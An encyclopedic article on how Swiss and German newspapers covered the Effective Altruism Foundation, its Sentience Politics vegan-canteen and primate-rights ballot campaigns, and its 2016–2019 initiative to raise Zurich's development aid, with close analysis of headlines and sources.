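# The Effective Altruism Foundation in the German-language and Swiss press

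## What was the Effective Altruism Foundation, and what record of its press coverage survives?

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF; Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus) was a charity with its legal seat in Basel and, from 2016, headquarters in Berlin. It promoted evidence-based giving, campaigned for animals through its project Sentience Politics, and supported research on preventing extreme future suffering. Swiss and German outlets reported on it mostly between 2014 and 2019, often because the foundation or its animal project had put a question to Swiss voters.

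Effective altruism is a philosophy and movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where time and money do the most good. The usual argument for it starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer. You walk past a pond in which a child is drowning. You can wade in safely, but the water will ruin your suit. The Giordano Bruno Stiftung, the German secular humanist foundation whose Swiss branch gave rise to EAF, presents this argument in its introduction *Effective Altruism*. There the suit costs 500 euros, and anyone who would sacrifice it for the child cannot consistently refuse the same sum to children far away. The rest of the argument is the empirical claim that some charities achieve several orders of magnitude more per euro than others, so choosing well matters at least as much as giving generously. The introduction gives the example of treatment against parasitic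 worms, where 200 euros can protect several hundred children.

### From a humanist association to a foundation

The Swiss branch, GBS Switzerland, was an association in Basel that ran effective altruism as a joint project with its German parent. It worked alongside a second Basel association, Effective Altruism Switzerland, which had obtained tax-deductible status slightly earlier and therefore had some of the large early donations and some of the staff on its books. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation's transparency page, GBS Switzerland transferred all its activities and funds to the new foundation in November 2015, and Effective Altruism Switzerland dissolved that December.

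The new foundation's charter said it would use scientific methods to "improve the quality of the lives of as many sentient beings" as possible. Sentient beings are those that can feel pleasure and pain, so this included animals from the start. The charter also mentioned poverty, animal suffering, international cooperation and the responsible use of future technologies. In the foundation's early years, much of its work was grantmaking. Its two predecessor associations allocated roughly CHF 795,000 in donations in 2014, and 62 percent of that went to other charities as grants.

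Sentience Politics accounted for about a seventh of spending in 2014. EAF says the project began that year, although its accounts show the project receiving a quarter of spending in 2013. The project opposed speciesism, which means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. It worked mainly through local ballot proposals, including ones for vegan meals in public canteens and basic rights for primates. In 2017 it became an independent Swiss association. According to EAF's *Update on the future of Sentience Politics*, Meret Schneider and Sophie Kwass took over as co-directors, while Jonas Vollmer and Tobias Pulver stayed on the board and EAF continued to provide operational support. Press reports on the animal campaigns after mid-2017 therefore concern a formally separate body that still had close ties to EAF.

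Raising for Effective Giving collected money from professional poker players. GBS Switzerland and a group of players launched it in July 2014 at the World Series of Poker in Las Vegas, and around 50 professionals had joined by the time the Giordano Bruno Stiftung described it. The pitch was that poker players already think in expected values, weighting each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the option with the best average, and that donors can choose charities the same way. Lucius Caviola, a co-founder and former director of EAF, puts the total raised at more than $14 million. EAF tried the same model in e-sports, fantasy sports and finance, but gave up when none of these attempts succeeded.

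The Foundational Research Institute drew the least public notice of EAF's projects and eventually absorbed the rest. Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute* dates it to July 2013, when the essayist Brian Tomasik polled his Facebook contacts for the name of a new organisation to study future suffering. Research received under 4 percent of the money in 2014. In 2016 EAF assigned the institute CHF 438,622 of its CHF 877,918 in unrestricted donations, almost exactly half, and gave Sentience Politics CHF 90,630. Donors who earmarked their gifts gave Sentience Politics more than twice as much as the institute. But when the board could choose, it put research on the future first, even in the year EAF launched the aid initiative that brought it the most coverage in Zurich.

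### The turn to future suffering

That choice reflected suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give priority to preventing suffering over creating happiness. Most versions allow that other things matter too. *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), from the institute now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues for this priority with thought experiments. In one, a traveller can fly to an empty planet and create a million happy beings, or fly to an inhabited one and relieve a thousand miserable beings. Many people would help the thousand. In another, a thousand perfectly contented monks sit in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes, and a button would fill their last minutes with euphoria. Pressing it seems kind but not urgent. Nobody would be so relaxed about a button that turned mild pain into agony, and the essay uses this contrast as evidence that suffering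 and happiness do not simply mirror each other.

The essay concedes that the argument has a weak point, because some people say they would accept a week of the worst torture in return for forty years of bliss. It replies that accepting this bargain for oneself does not show that it is fair to impose it on someone else.

Applied to the very long run, this ethics leads to a concern with s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor set out the case in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They point out that preventing human extinction, the usual concern of people who worry about the far future, does not guarantee a good outcome. A civilisation that spreads through space could contain vastly more minds than have ever lived, and many of them might suffer. An s-risk can occur even if humanity survives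 and flourishes, for example if an event adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. The suffering could be a by-product of some large project, possibly one run by artificial intelligence (AI) with no concern for it, or one side in a conflict could threaten to cause it as a form of extortion.

EAF's direction changed accordingly. After a change of management at the end of 2016, it concluded that it had grown too fast, from about 12.5 full-time posts to 25 within a year. In its *Annual Review 2017*, it dropped the label "think tank" and adopted a new vision, "a world without extreme suffering", with particular attention to s-risks. In 2018 it handed its work with local effective altruism groups to others. In 2019 it moved from Berlin to London, having decided, partly on the advice of others in the movement, to do less public moral advocacy and more research. When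 Zurich voted on foreign aid in November 2019, EAF, which was behind the original proposal, was working mostly on conflicts between advanced AI systems, according to its plans for 2020.

On 6 March 2020 the research institute became the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020), and only the legal entities kept the EAF name. The old name no longer described the work, and in Britain people could easily confuse it with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a separate organisation in Oxford. The staff left "suffering" out of the new name because they had found that academics associated the word with direct charity or activism. The center has since become independent. The Swiss foundation has been in formal liquidation since 16 December 2024, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation. The German association of the same name, in Berlin, is no longer active as of 2025.

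### How a popular initiative makes news

A popular initiative is a Swiss proposal that goes to a binding public vote once enough voters have signed it. A national initiative needs 100,000 signatures, and one in the city of Zurich needs 3,000 within six months. Jonas Vollmer of EAF describes the city procedure in *EAF's ballot initiative doubled Zurich's development aid*, his account of the foundation's 2016 "1% initiative", which proposed that Zurich give one percent of its budget to highly effective aid organisations. Voters have to sign by hand and in person. A collector gets about ten signatures an hour, and EAF aimed to collect a fifth more than it needed.

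The proposal then goes to the city authorities. Zurich has an executive, the Stadtrat, and a parliament, the Gemeinderat. Vollmer's English account calls both "the city council". The official recommendation strongly influences voters. After a hostile first response, Vollmer put the original proposal's chance at the ballot below one percent. The authorities can also put a counterproposal, an alternative text, on the same ballot. The sponsors can then offer to withdraw their own version in return for better wording in the official one. Zurich's voters had historically accepted three in four counterproposals, so a sponsor may achieve more by bargaining well than by insisting on the original.

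Each of these stages gives a newspaper a dated event and usually a politician to quote. Vollmer's list of media reports on the 1% initiative has six items from 2016. Three appeared between 24 and 26 May, around the day collectors went out on the streets, and two on 14 December, when the media reported that the initiative had qualified. A group that editors would not otherwise contact can therefore count on several rounds of coverage over some years. EAF spent only about $9,000 in cash on collecting signatures in Zurich, although Vollmer values the senior staff time at $190,000.

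Publicity was part of the plan. The Giordano Bruno Stiftung said it expected canteen initiatives to be effective partly because they attract "considerable media attention". Vollmer later admitted that he had overestimated how much publicity for the 1% initiative would help the movement.

### The outlets and the surviving record

Vollmer's list of 21 items is the fullest for the Zurich vote. The table shows how these items are distributed among the outlets that matter most for EAF's coverage.

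| Outlet | What it is | Items on Vollmer's list |
|---|---|---|
| Neue Zürcher Zeitung (NZZ) | Daily newspaper in Zurich | 7 |
| Tages-Anzeiger | Daily newspaper in Zurich | 4 |
| Limmattaler Zeitung | Regional newspaper for the Limmat valley, west of Zurich | 4 |
| SRF | Radio, television and online broadcaster for German-speaking Switzerland | 2 |
| 20 Minuten | Free daily newspaper | 1 |
| Blick | Swiss tabloid | 0 |
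| Migros-Magazin | Weekly magazine that shares its name with the retailer Migros | 0 |
| Die Zeit | German weekly newspaper from Hamburg | 0 |
| Jungle World | German weekly newspaper from Berlin | 0 |

The other three items come from the Swiss news sites Top Online and nau.ch. A zero means only that Vollmer listed nothing from that outlet on this vote.

Vollmer also argued for the initiative in person before the city parliament's finance commission, so when he sorts the reports into "mostly positive" and "more critical" phases, he is judging coverage of his own campaign. He did include unfriendly headlines, and he called some of the criticism reasonable. Fifteen of the 21 items on his list have no date. The list is probably incomplete as well. *The Foundation in the Media*, a record that the DEAR Foundation, a Swiss charity, keeps of its own press appearances, includes an NZZ guest commentary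 on the result by Sonja Dinner from 18 November 2019, and nothing on Vollmer's list clearly matches it.

Paywalls are the larger obstacle, because many of the articles are open only to subscribers and other readers see just the headline. A headline is good evidence that a paper covered the story and of how its editors chose to present it, but poor evidence of whom the reporter interviewed or how much space opponents got.

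EAF's yearly reports name outlets but seldom articles for coverage beyond the Zurich vote. *Our plans for 2017* mentions the magazine Beobachter, the NZZ and its student title NZZ Campus, the German papers FAZ and Freitag, and the broadcasters 3sat and SRF. The review for 2017 adds Deutschlandfunk Kultur and Spiegel Online. For 2018, EAF planned to accept only the very best media opportunities, above all formats with room to discuss effective altruism in depth, so the longer interviews partly reflect its choices about whom to talk to.

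The recollections of those involved cannot replace the missing articles either. Caviola writes that 70 percent of Zurich's voters approved an initiative for one percent of the city budget, about $8 million a year, but they approved a much smaller counterproposal. One percent of the budget would have been roughly ten times the $8 million Caviola gives.

Some of the coverage is still publicly available. A University of Basel website hosts a copy of *Wieviel Gutes ist gut genug* ("How much good is good enough"), a Migros-Magazin article of 16 July 2018. The article features Meret Schneider and mentions EAF as a source of career advice.

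## How did the press report the campaigns for vegan canteen meals and primate rights?

Sentience Politics first campaigned on canteen food. In spring 2014 it launched a popular initiative in the canton of Basel-Stadt called "Nachhaltige und faire Ernährung" (sustainable and fair food), a title it later used again in Zurich and Lucerne. The news site watson covered the launch on 23 March 2014 with a matter-of-fact headline about popular initiatives "for vegan menus in schools and homes". GBS Switzerland was still the parent body of Sentience Politics at the time.

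### Basel: what "compulsion" would have meant

Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Abstimmung vom 4. März 2018* (2018), the official booklet for voters, contains the full text of the initiative, which would have added a chapter to the canton's environmental protection act. The canton would have had to publish guidelines on eating more plants, with recommendations for consuming fewer animal products. It would also have had to promote vegetarian and vegan dishes in public canteens, give cooks incentives to learn to make them, and familiarise pupils with them as far as it could. The strictest clause would have required any public canteen that offered a choice of menus to add a vegan one every day. Canteens with a single menu would have been exempt from that clause, and no clause restricted what diners could order.

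The cantonal parliament voted 85 to 5 to recommend rejecting the initiative. The government conceded that heavy meat consumption harms the climate and people's health, but it objected that the initiative reduced sustainable food to plant-based food and left out transport, seasons, soil and waste. It also warned that prevention based on "Zwang" (compulsion) is counterproductive.

On 4 March 2018 voters rejected the initiative by 40,689 to 19,948, according to Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Kantonale Abstimmung vom 4. März 2018* (2018). The initiative won 32.9 percent of the vote on a turnout of 60 percent. Support was 34 percent in the city of Basel and 24 percent in neighbouring Riehen. In *Sustainable food*, an overview of its canteen campaigns, Sentience still calls the result "a clear signal" to restaurants and canteens.

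The booklet's pages on the canteen initiative name neither Sentience Politics nor EAF. They call the sponsors only "the initiative committee", so a voter who relied on the booklet would not have learned who started the campaign.

### Zurich: from Blick's question to a milder text

The word "Zwang" (compulsion) had entered the debate three years earlier. When the group launched its Zurich initiative on 7 March 2015, the tabloid Blick ran the headline "Kommt jetzt der Vegan-Zwang in Zürich?" (Is vegan compulsion now coming to Zurich?). The word was wrong for diners, because the initiative asked canteens to offer plant-based dishes and anyone who wanted meat could still order it. It fits canteen operators somewhat better, since a rule like Basel's would have obliged them to cook an extra dish. Blick phrased the headline as a question, but a reader who saw nothing else could easily have imagined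 a ban on meat.

Meret Schneider, the group's former co-director, has continued to support offering vegan meals without making them compulsory. In 2025, as a Green member of the National Council (the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament), she opposed a demand for all-vegan university canteens, saying she wanted more vegan food but not only vegan food. She thought the demand would entrench both sides and encourage talk of a culture war.

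Zurich's executive asked the city parliament on 29 June 2016 to reject the initiative, and it was still on the parliament's agenda the following year (Gemeinderat Zürich, 2017). The parliament answered with a counterproposal that committed the city to environmentally friendly food and to informing residents about how diet affects the global climate. About 60 percent of voters accepted it, according to Sentience.

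Limmattaler Zeitung headed its report of the outcome "Es darf auch vegan sein: Die Stadt Zürich muss umweltschonende Ernährung fördern" (It may be vegan too: the city of Zurich must promote environmentally friendly food). The headline accurately distinguishes the city's duty ("muss") from the option of vegan food ("darf"). It differs from Blick's coverage partly because Blick was announcing a campaigners' draft, whereas Limmattaler Zeitung was reporting a milder text that the parliament had written and the voters had passed.

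### Lucerne: a narrow vote and a named sponsor

In Lucerne the group launched its initiative on 24 September 2016 and says it collected 1,000 signatures in 48 hours. By 23 November it had handed in 1,143 valid signatures, more than the 800 it needed. The Luzerner Rundschau ran the friendliest of the canteen headlines on 6 October, "Luzern mag es vegan" (Lucerne likes it vegan).

In Stadt Luzern's *Nachhaltige und faire Ernährung* (2017), the city executive agreed with the campaigners that food causes about 30 percent of the environmental damage from Swiss consumption and production. But it expected residents to see rules favouring one diet as "Bevormundung" (paternalism) and resent them. It also complained that the draft's aim was unclear because it used "sustainable", "plant-based", "vegetarian" and "vegan" partly as synonyms. This was a better objection than Blick's. Blick pretended that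 people would be forced to eat fewer animal products, but the draft would have made the city recommend this.

The executive's counterproposal dealt with "grey energy", the energy used in making, transporting, storing, selling and disposing of a product. The Greens thought it too weak and added an article that committed the city to promoting sustainable food and informing people about diet and climate. The city parliament passed the enlarged version by 24 votes to 22, and the campaigners withdrew their own proposal. Three centre-right and right-wing parties, the CVP, FDP and SVP, then joined the local hotel and restaurant associations to force a referendum. They collected 1,023 valid signatures and argued that it was not the town hall's job to recommend what people eat. On 23 September 2018 voters approved the parliament's version, again with about 60 percent in favour.

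By then the text no longer included a daily vegan menu. The Basel version, which included one, had lost by two to one six months earlier, while the proposals in the other two cities, which asked only for promotion and information, won comfortable majorities. Opponents who talked about compulsion may therefore have identified what voters disliked. But the cities had different electorates, and Basel's parliament had recommended a No, while the other two parliaments had written the texts that won.

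Lucerne's officials said much more about EAF than Basel's did. Stadt Luzern's *Gegenvorschlag zur Initiative «Nachhaltige und faire Ernährung»* (2017), a press release of 4 December 2017, said that EAF was behind the initiative and that the foundation worked for animal welfare and therefore for a diet low in meat. The referendum booklet, Stadt Luzern's *Erläuterungen des Stadtrates zur städtischen Volksabstimmung vom 23. September 2018* (2018), still described Sentience Politics as an EAF project. Both statements were out of date, because Sentience Politics was independent by then. The press release also made EAF sound like an animal charity, although its priority was already research on future suffering.

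In Bern the group avoided a popular vote. It worked out a proposal with politicians from several parties, and the city parliament accepted it in October 2016.

### Berlin: a petition and its price

On 10 October 2016 Sentience Politics took the idea to Germany. It began collecting signatures in the Berlin district of Friedrichshain-Kreuzberg, together with the vegetarian association Vebu and the Albert Schweitzer Foundation, an animal-protection charity. The petition, the first vegan citizens' petition in Germany, asked for a vegan option every day in all schools and in the town hall.

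The Berlin headlines were calm, and none mentioned compulsion. Berliner Zeitung ran "Bürgerbegehren fordert veganes Essen in Kantinen" (Citizens' petition demands vegan food in canteens), neues deutschland ran "Vegan auch in der Bezirkskantine" (Vegan in the district canteen too), and Berliner Woche ran "Veganes Bürgerbegehren" (Vegan citizens' petition). The demand may have seemed less exotic in a city with about 95,000 vegans and more than 50 vegan restaurants.

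The campaigners needed signatures from three percent of the district's electorate. Berliner Woche reported this threshold and put it at about 6,000 people, with a deadline in April 2017. Bozic (2016), in *Vegane Kaffeefahrt*, a hostile column in Jungle World, gave the number as 6,012 but called it two percent of the district's residents. Both percentages give about 6,000, because the district had roughly 200,000 eligible voters and roughly 300,000 inhabitants, many of whom were too young to vote or lacked the required citizenship.

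Canteen managers objected to the cost. The catering magazine gv-praxis reported on 28 October that the district office estimated a vegan meal would cost 1.25 euros more than a conventional one. The campaigners argued about the climate and the suffering of farmed animals, which does not address the objection to price. The estimate is also hard to judge without knowing how many people would order the vegan meal, because the extra cost is per plate. The group's overview of its canteen campaigns covers Basel, Zurich, Lucerne and Bern but gives no result for Berlin.

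Bozic wrote that EAF had founded Sentience Politics and that Adriano Mannino was the foundation's president. He thought little of either organisation, but his was the plainest newspaper statement of the connection between them. The Berlin headlines name no sponsor. His column is mainly an attack on Mannino, yet it accurately describes the demand as a vegan menu that every school and district canteen would have to offer. He was wrong about the Swiss timetable, expecting Basel, Lucerne and Zurich all to vote in 2017.

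### Primate rights in Basel

In June 2016 the group began collecting signatures for a proposal to amend the Basel constitution. The wording that Sentience Politics published would add "the right of non-human primates to life and to bodily and mental integrity" to the constitution's list of guaranteed rights.

*Grundrechte für Primaten* (Fasel, Blattner and colleagues, 2016), the group's position paper, proposes a core of basic rights for other primates, similar to the one humans have, that cannot be overridden by weighing interests. According to the paper, Swiss law protects the dignity and welfare of animals but weighs them against other interests, so an authority may allow an experiment that maims or kills a monkey if the expected gain in knowledge is large enough. The paper cites an experiment at the University of Fribourg, approved by the cantonal commission, in which researchers cut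 the spinal cords of two macaques to paralyse one hand of each, had them fetch food with that hand for months, and then killed them. Basel was the obvious place for a campaign because laboratories there used almost 180 primates in 2014, 71 percent of all those in Swiss research, and the zoo kept about 130 more.

Three early headlines described this proposal quite differently. Le Courrier, a French-language daily in Geneva, wrote on 23 June 2016 that an initiative sought "to limit the suffering of primates". A day later, watson announced an end to experiments on monkeys and said Basel animal campaigners were demanding "Gleichstellung von Mensch und Affe" (equal status for humans and apes). On 10 July, Le Matin Dimanche reported that the idea of rights for primates was gaining ground in Basel.

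Watson's version overstates the clause, which listed two rights and nothing else that equal status would involve. It has some basis in the position paper, where Fasel and colleagues call humans and other primates equal in their interest in not suffering and not being killed. The article was more exact than its headline. In it, Watson explained that observational studies could continue, that very few medical experiments could, and that the zoo would have to change its breeding and enclosures considerably. Editors had already joked about such ideas. The headline of *Speziesismus* (Höfler, 2015), an NZZ am Sonntag feature about people who see the human in the animal, included "Wahlrecht für Katzen!" (Votes for cats!).

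Critics feared that the campaign would lead to rights for other animals, and Schneider openly hoped it would. Camille Krafft's article in Le Matin Dimanche reported Schneider's view that the initiative was a first step. *Primatismus* (Renninger and Buch, 2018), a critique from the University of Zurich, described the proposal as a break with the classical animal protection that Swiss voters had approved in 1978. Its subtitle, "How vegans try to undermine animal protection", is tendentious, since the clause had nothing to do with food, but the word "vegans" linked the primate campaign to the canteen dispute.

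The campaigners handed in 3,080 valid signatures in 2017. In January 2018 the Basel parliament declared the initiative inadmissible, considering it contrary to higher law. The Basel Court of Appeal and the Federal Supreme Court both disagreed. The legal dispute delayed the vote until 13 February 2022, when 25.3 percent voted in favour. Basel was the first region anywhere to vote on fundamental rights for animals.

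Coverage around the vote was more sober than in 2016. SwissCommunity's *Fundamental rights for primates*, an article for Swiss citizens abroad, quoted the law professor Peter V. Kunz, who said that Swiss law treats killing an animal as "damage to property" and that the proposal would be a paradigm shift. It also reported opponents' fears for pharmaceutical research and the zoo. *Das Tier und wir*, a feature in the Swiss press, presented the campaign for a national ban on animal experiments and the debate about a local popular initiative as signs that people were rethinking their treatment of animals. The broadcaster swissinfo reported that voters had declined to give non-human primates "limited rights", which was closer to the clause than watson's "equal status".

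A reporter in 2016 could easily have found the connection to EAF, because the position paper lists Mannino as president of Sentience Politics and he was also president of the foundation. Watson's headline mentions only "Basel animal campaigners", and the two French headlines name no organisation. By the time of the vote, reporters had less reason to look for a connection to EAF. SwissCommunity introduced Sentience Politics by quoting its executive director, Silvano Lieger, who called it a "political organisation that fights for the rights of non-human animals".

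### The campaigns after independence

In 2018, after separating from EAF, the group began its largest campaign, a national initiative to phase out factory farming over 25 years. The initiative had gathered more than 100,000 verified signatures by September 2019. The federal government wanted to put a counterproposal to voters, but parliament declined in March 2022. An early poll found 55 percent in favour of the initiative. Opponents, who had roughly five times as much campaign money, argued that Switzerland had no factory farming to abolish. On 25 September 2022 the initiative received more than a million votes, or 37.1 percent, and Basel-Stadt was the only canton to approve it.

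Shortly before the vote, Stucki (2022) argued in *Klimaschutz geht durch den Magen*, an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, that an animal protection proposal mattered greatly for climate policy. Swissinfo headlined its report of the result "Voters reject ethical overhaul of animal farming rules". Neither Stucki's opening nor the Swissinfo headline mentions EAF, and there was no longer any reason to mention it.

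In October 2025, 20 Minuten covered another national proposal from Sentience Politics. Lanz (2025), in *Volksinitiative fordert*, reported that the group wanted the state to guarantee all farm animals regular outdoor access, with rules for imports as well. Its co-director, Naomi Rey, told him that most Swiss farm animals see the sky only once, on the day of their slaughter. The committee planned to start collecting signatures in spring 2026 for a rare form of initiative, in which campaigners state a goal and parliament drafts the constitutional text. No committee had successfully submitted one since 1980, mainly because it means giving up control of the wording. That may matter less to Sentience Politics, since politicians wrote the texts that succeeded in Zurich and Lucerne.

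The Swiss farmers' union called the plan "eine Zwängerei", an attempt to get one's way by asking again after a refusal. Voters had clearly rejected the factory-farming initiative three years earlier. Respondents to an online poll by 20 Minuten were more sympathetic. Of the 4,831 self-selected participants, 58 percent called outdoor access a must, and another 14 percent wanted it with flexible solutions for farmers.

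Lanz introduced Sentience Politics as the group behind the Basel primate initiative and named its three partner organisations. He did not mention EAF, whose Swiss foundation was by then in liquidation.

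## How did the press report the initiative to raise Zurich's aid budget?

EAF began collecting signatures for its 1% initiative on 25 May 2016, a few weeks before Sentience Politics started campaigning in the streets of Basel for its primate proposal. Most of the volunteers were animal rights activists whom EAF already knew, although the 1% initiative was meant to help people.

The draft, which Vollmer reprints in *EAF’s ballot initiative doubled Zurich’s development aid*, would have written the one percent into Zurich's municipal code. The city would have had to choose projects that independent research, "in particular" randomised controlled trials, had found to be cost-effective. In such a trial, researchers choose at random who receives a programme, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the programme and not to who signed up. A third clause would have required the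 city to press the canton and the federal government to raise Swiss aid to one percent of national income.

One percent of the budget was about $87 million a year, while the city was spending about $3 million on aid. The initiative would also have changed the kind of aid the city paid for. Stadt Zürich's *2,215 Millionen Franken für Entwicklungshilfe im Ausland* (2009) lists 41 projects that shared 2.215 million francs that year, an average of 54,000 francs each. Caritas received 100,000 francs to support the peace process in Ixil, Guatemala, and the Bethlehem Mission received 30,000 to train carpenters and locksmiths in Zambia. Researchers can use a randomized trial to test whether a training course raises incomes, but they can't randomly assign peace processes.

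### The launch and the price of a life

In the justification attached to the draft, EAF complained that critics kept questioning the value of aid as a whole, especially in the media. The first reports gave little cause for this complaint. On 25 May, 20 Minuten ran the headline "Zürich soll 1% des Budgets an Hilfswerke überweisen" (Zurich should transfer 1% of its budget to aid organisations), and Limmattaler Zeitung had a similar one the next day. Both headlines were accurate but left out the condition that the aid had to be effective, which for EAF was the purpose of the initiative.

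A day earlier, the Tages-Anzeiger had run the headline "Mit 2800 Franken können Sie einem Kind das Leben retten" (With 2,800 francs you can save a child's life). The paper printed the sentence in quotation marks, as someone else's claim, but the headline names neither the speaker nor a source for the figure. The figure resembles estimates for malaria nets by GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, which divide the cost of distributing the nets by the number of deaths they probably prevent. Most nets go to children who would have survived anyway, so such a figure is an average over a large distribution, and nobody can identify which child a particular 2,800 francs saved.

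The claim is also harder to apply to voters than to donors. At that price, $87 million would save roughly 30,000 children a year, but only if the city spent everything on the cheapest way of saving lives and the price stayed the same however much money arrived. The initiative promised neither of these things. It mentioned global poverty and health as priorities, and much useful work in those fields does not save lives.

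On 14 June the Tages-Anzeiger's Politblog published "Lasst uns 1 Prozent gegen die Armut spenden!" (Let us donate 1 percent against poverty!). Vollmer lists the post without an author. The headline is an appeal, so the post counts as opinion rather than news reporting. It shows that the paper gave supporters space, but not that its reporters agreed with them.

When the initiative qualified in December, Top Online reported it in four words. The Tages-Anzeiger wrote "1 Prozent für die Ärmsten: Stadtzürcher stimmen ab" (1 percent for the poorest: Zurich residents to vote), but the proposal for one percent of the budget never went to a vote.

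### From rejection to a counterproposal

On 21 March 2018, the city executive asked the city parliament to reject the initiative, according to Gemeinderat Zürich's *Substanzielles Protokoll 45. Sitzung des Gemeinderats von Zürich* (2019). Limmattaler Zeitung's headline simply reported the rejection. The NZZ's headline described the initiative as one "die massiv mehr Geld für die Entwicklungshilfe fordert" (that demands massively more money for development aid). "Massively" is fair because the initiative sought a 29-fold increase, though the word sounds loaded.

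Vollmer calls the reports from this phase "more critical", but the criticism in the two headlines comes from the executive, whose decision the papers were reporting. Vollmer himself came to accept much of the criticism. He writes that EAF had asked for too much money and relied too heavily on randomised trials, because its staff disagreed about the proposal and had not taken the time to resolve their differences. Influential charities also disliked the emphasis on trials. Vollmer also wishes that EAF's policy paper had said more about work on government policy and other efforts that may fail but could achieve more than well-tested programmes. After these first reactions, EAF planned to withdraw the initiative before any vote to spare effective altruism the bad publicity, and hoped for a good counterproposal.

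The city's first draft of a counterproposal contained nothing about effectiveness. On 28 June 2018 Vollmer presented the initiative to the parliament's finance commission and promised to withdraw it if the draft was changed. The revised text set the aid budget at between 0.3 and 1 tax percentage point (Steuerprozent), the unit in which Zurich sets its municipal tax rate. This came to about $5–17 million a year. The city could pay less, or nothing, if it had a balance-sheet deficit or if its last three annual accounts showed a combined deficit of more than 30 million francs. Its grants were to be guided by existing research on effectiveness and cost-effectiveness, and by transparency and ecology. The revised text left out the initiative's provisions on randomised trials and the duty to lobby the federal government.

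Parliament approved this version by 79 votes to 38, with the Social Democrats (SP), Greens, Green Liberals (GLP), Alternative List (AL) and Protestant EVP in favour and the FDP and SVP against. The bargaining took place in 2018, but the vote almost certainly came in April 2019. The initiative was on the agenda for 10 April, and Vollmer cites page 883 of the minutes for the result. The minutes had reached page 928 by 8 May (Gemeinderat Zürich, 2019).

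The new unit made the proposal harder to explain. One percent of the budget was $87 million, but one tax percentage point was worth only about a fifth of that. The NZZ still kept calling it the "1-Prozent-Vorlage" (1 percent proposal). On its billboards, the campaign promised "one tax percent against global poverty", though the city would have to give only 0.3 points and could give at most one.

### The opponents' case

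Noémie Zurlinden, a doctoral student in development economics, and Patrick Stadler, who had worked at a Swiss aid agency, ran EAF's side of the campaign. They joined the supporting parties' committee, which had about $20,000 to spend, a quarter of it from EAF. The work included a press conference and interviews.

Metzler (2019) gave the fullest account of the arguments on both sides in a page for the Tages-Anzeiger of 9 November, eight days before the vote, headlined "Zu reich zum Nicht-Spenden" (Too rich not to give). The SVP argued that aid was a task for the federal government and that in most cases it did no good anyway. The FDP feared a bloated bureaucracy and complained that supporters had no clear idea where the money should go.

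The SVP's first argument had some support in practice, since about 60 percent of the municipalities in the canton of Zurich gave nothing, according to an NZZ analysis that Metzler cites. But the city of Zurich had had its own aid rules since 1972, and a No would have left them in force, so voters were deciding how much to give and by what criteria, not whether to give. The SVP's Martin Götzl repeated the argument after the vote, telling the city parliament on 11 December that humanitarian aid was not Zurich's task. Luca Maggi replied, according to the minutes in Gemeinderat Zürich (2019), that federal law expressly provides for cooperation with cantons and municipalities, and that the clear Yes had given the task more weight.

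Zurlinden answered the charge that aid is useless by saying researchers had shown that distributing mosquito nets reduces deaths from malaria. She did not say how much it costs to save a life, at least in this article, so her claim was easier to defend than the 2016 figure of 2,800 francs. Her example refutes the view that aid never works. It is weaker evidence against the SVP's claim that aid is useless in most cases, because the city did not have to buy nets and the projects it had funded in the past were very different.

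The FDP's objections were better. The counterproposal required the city to keep the cost of awarding grants as low as possible, but somebody has to read the research, and the more professional selection of projects that Vollmer himself hoped for is likely to take staff. He conceded after the vote that it was "pretty unclear" where the money would go. The original initiative had been much more definite about the evidence it called for. EAF gave up that precision to get a text that could pass, which made the FDP's complaint partly true.

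### What readers learned about EAF and Pomeranz

Metzler's article opens with the amused remark that the sponsor, EAF, did not even have a proper Zurich website and would probably still win a vote costing the city millions every year. He described EAF as the Swiss section of a network from the English-speaking world, active mainly at universities, that aims to help suffering people as effectively as possible. He also mentioned that critics accuse effective altruists of being one-dimensional. He did not mention animals or the far future, so voters would not have learned from the article that these were by then the main interests of the people behind the proposal.

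A second economist, Dina Pomeranz, then an assistant professor at the University of Zurich, supported the proposal in the article. She said that a globalised city benefits from international talent and exchange, so it made sense that people wanted to give something back to the less privileged. She added that new methods and more data had made the effects of aid much easier to measure, and that the city had practical options similar to the federal government's despite its smaller budget.

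Metzler introduced her only by her university post and field. According to Vollmer, she was also a member of EAF's advisory board, had been in touch with the foundation for many years, and had offered to campaign publicly for the counterproposal. She gave several interviews about it. The article should have mentioned her connection to EAF, because readers would naturally have taken her for an outside expert. Her expertise was real, and her advisory role does not affect the validity of what she said about measurement. The article quotes no independent economist and names no opposing politician.

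There are smaller errors. The caption gives the cost as 2 to 18 million francs, while the article correctly gives 5 to 18 million. Metzler also shortened the deficit rule so that a single shortfall of 30 million francs seems to cancel the obligation, but the rule's text refers to three years taken together.

### The result and Vollmer's verdict on the coverage

On 17 November 2019, 69.7 percent voted for the counterproposal on a turnout of 36 percent. Vollmer had put the chance of a Yes at 77 percent, partly because a national survey had found that 59 percent of voters, and 85 percent of those on the left, favoured more foreign aid.

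Some headlines covered the aid vote together with the three other questions Zurich decided that day, two of which were building projects costing over 50 million francs each. The Tages-Anzeiger summed up the results as "Viermal Ja in der Stadt Zürich" (Four times Yes in the city of Zurich), and one NZZ headline listed aid next to new buildings and conversions. SRF gave aid more prominence with "Zürich spricht Millionen für die Entwicklungshilfe" (Zurich grants millions for development aid). The headlines in nau.ch and Limmattaler Zeitung both contain the phrase "neue Regeln für Zahlungen an Entwicklungshilfe" (new rules for payments to development aid), so the two sites may well have used the same agency report.

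Vollmer judges the coverage "mostly positive" at the launch, during the campaign and after the vote. The 21 headlines he cites give only limited support for this.

| Phase | Items | Neutral headline | Favourable | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2016 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Rejection by the executive | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Vote campaign, 2019 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After the vote | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

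The 17 neutral headlines come from ordinary news reports. The other four are quotations or opinion. The two from the launch, the 2,800-franc claim and the Politblog appeal, both favored EAF, so Vollmer's description is reasonable for 2016, if a little generous.

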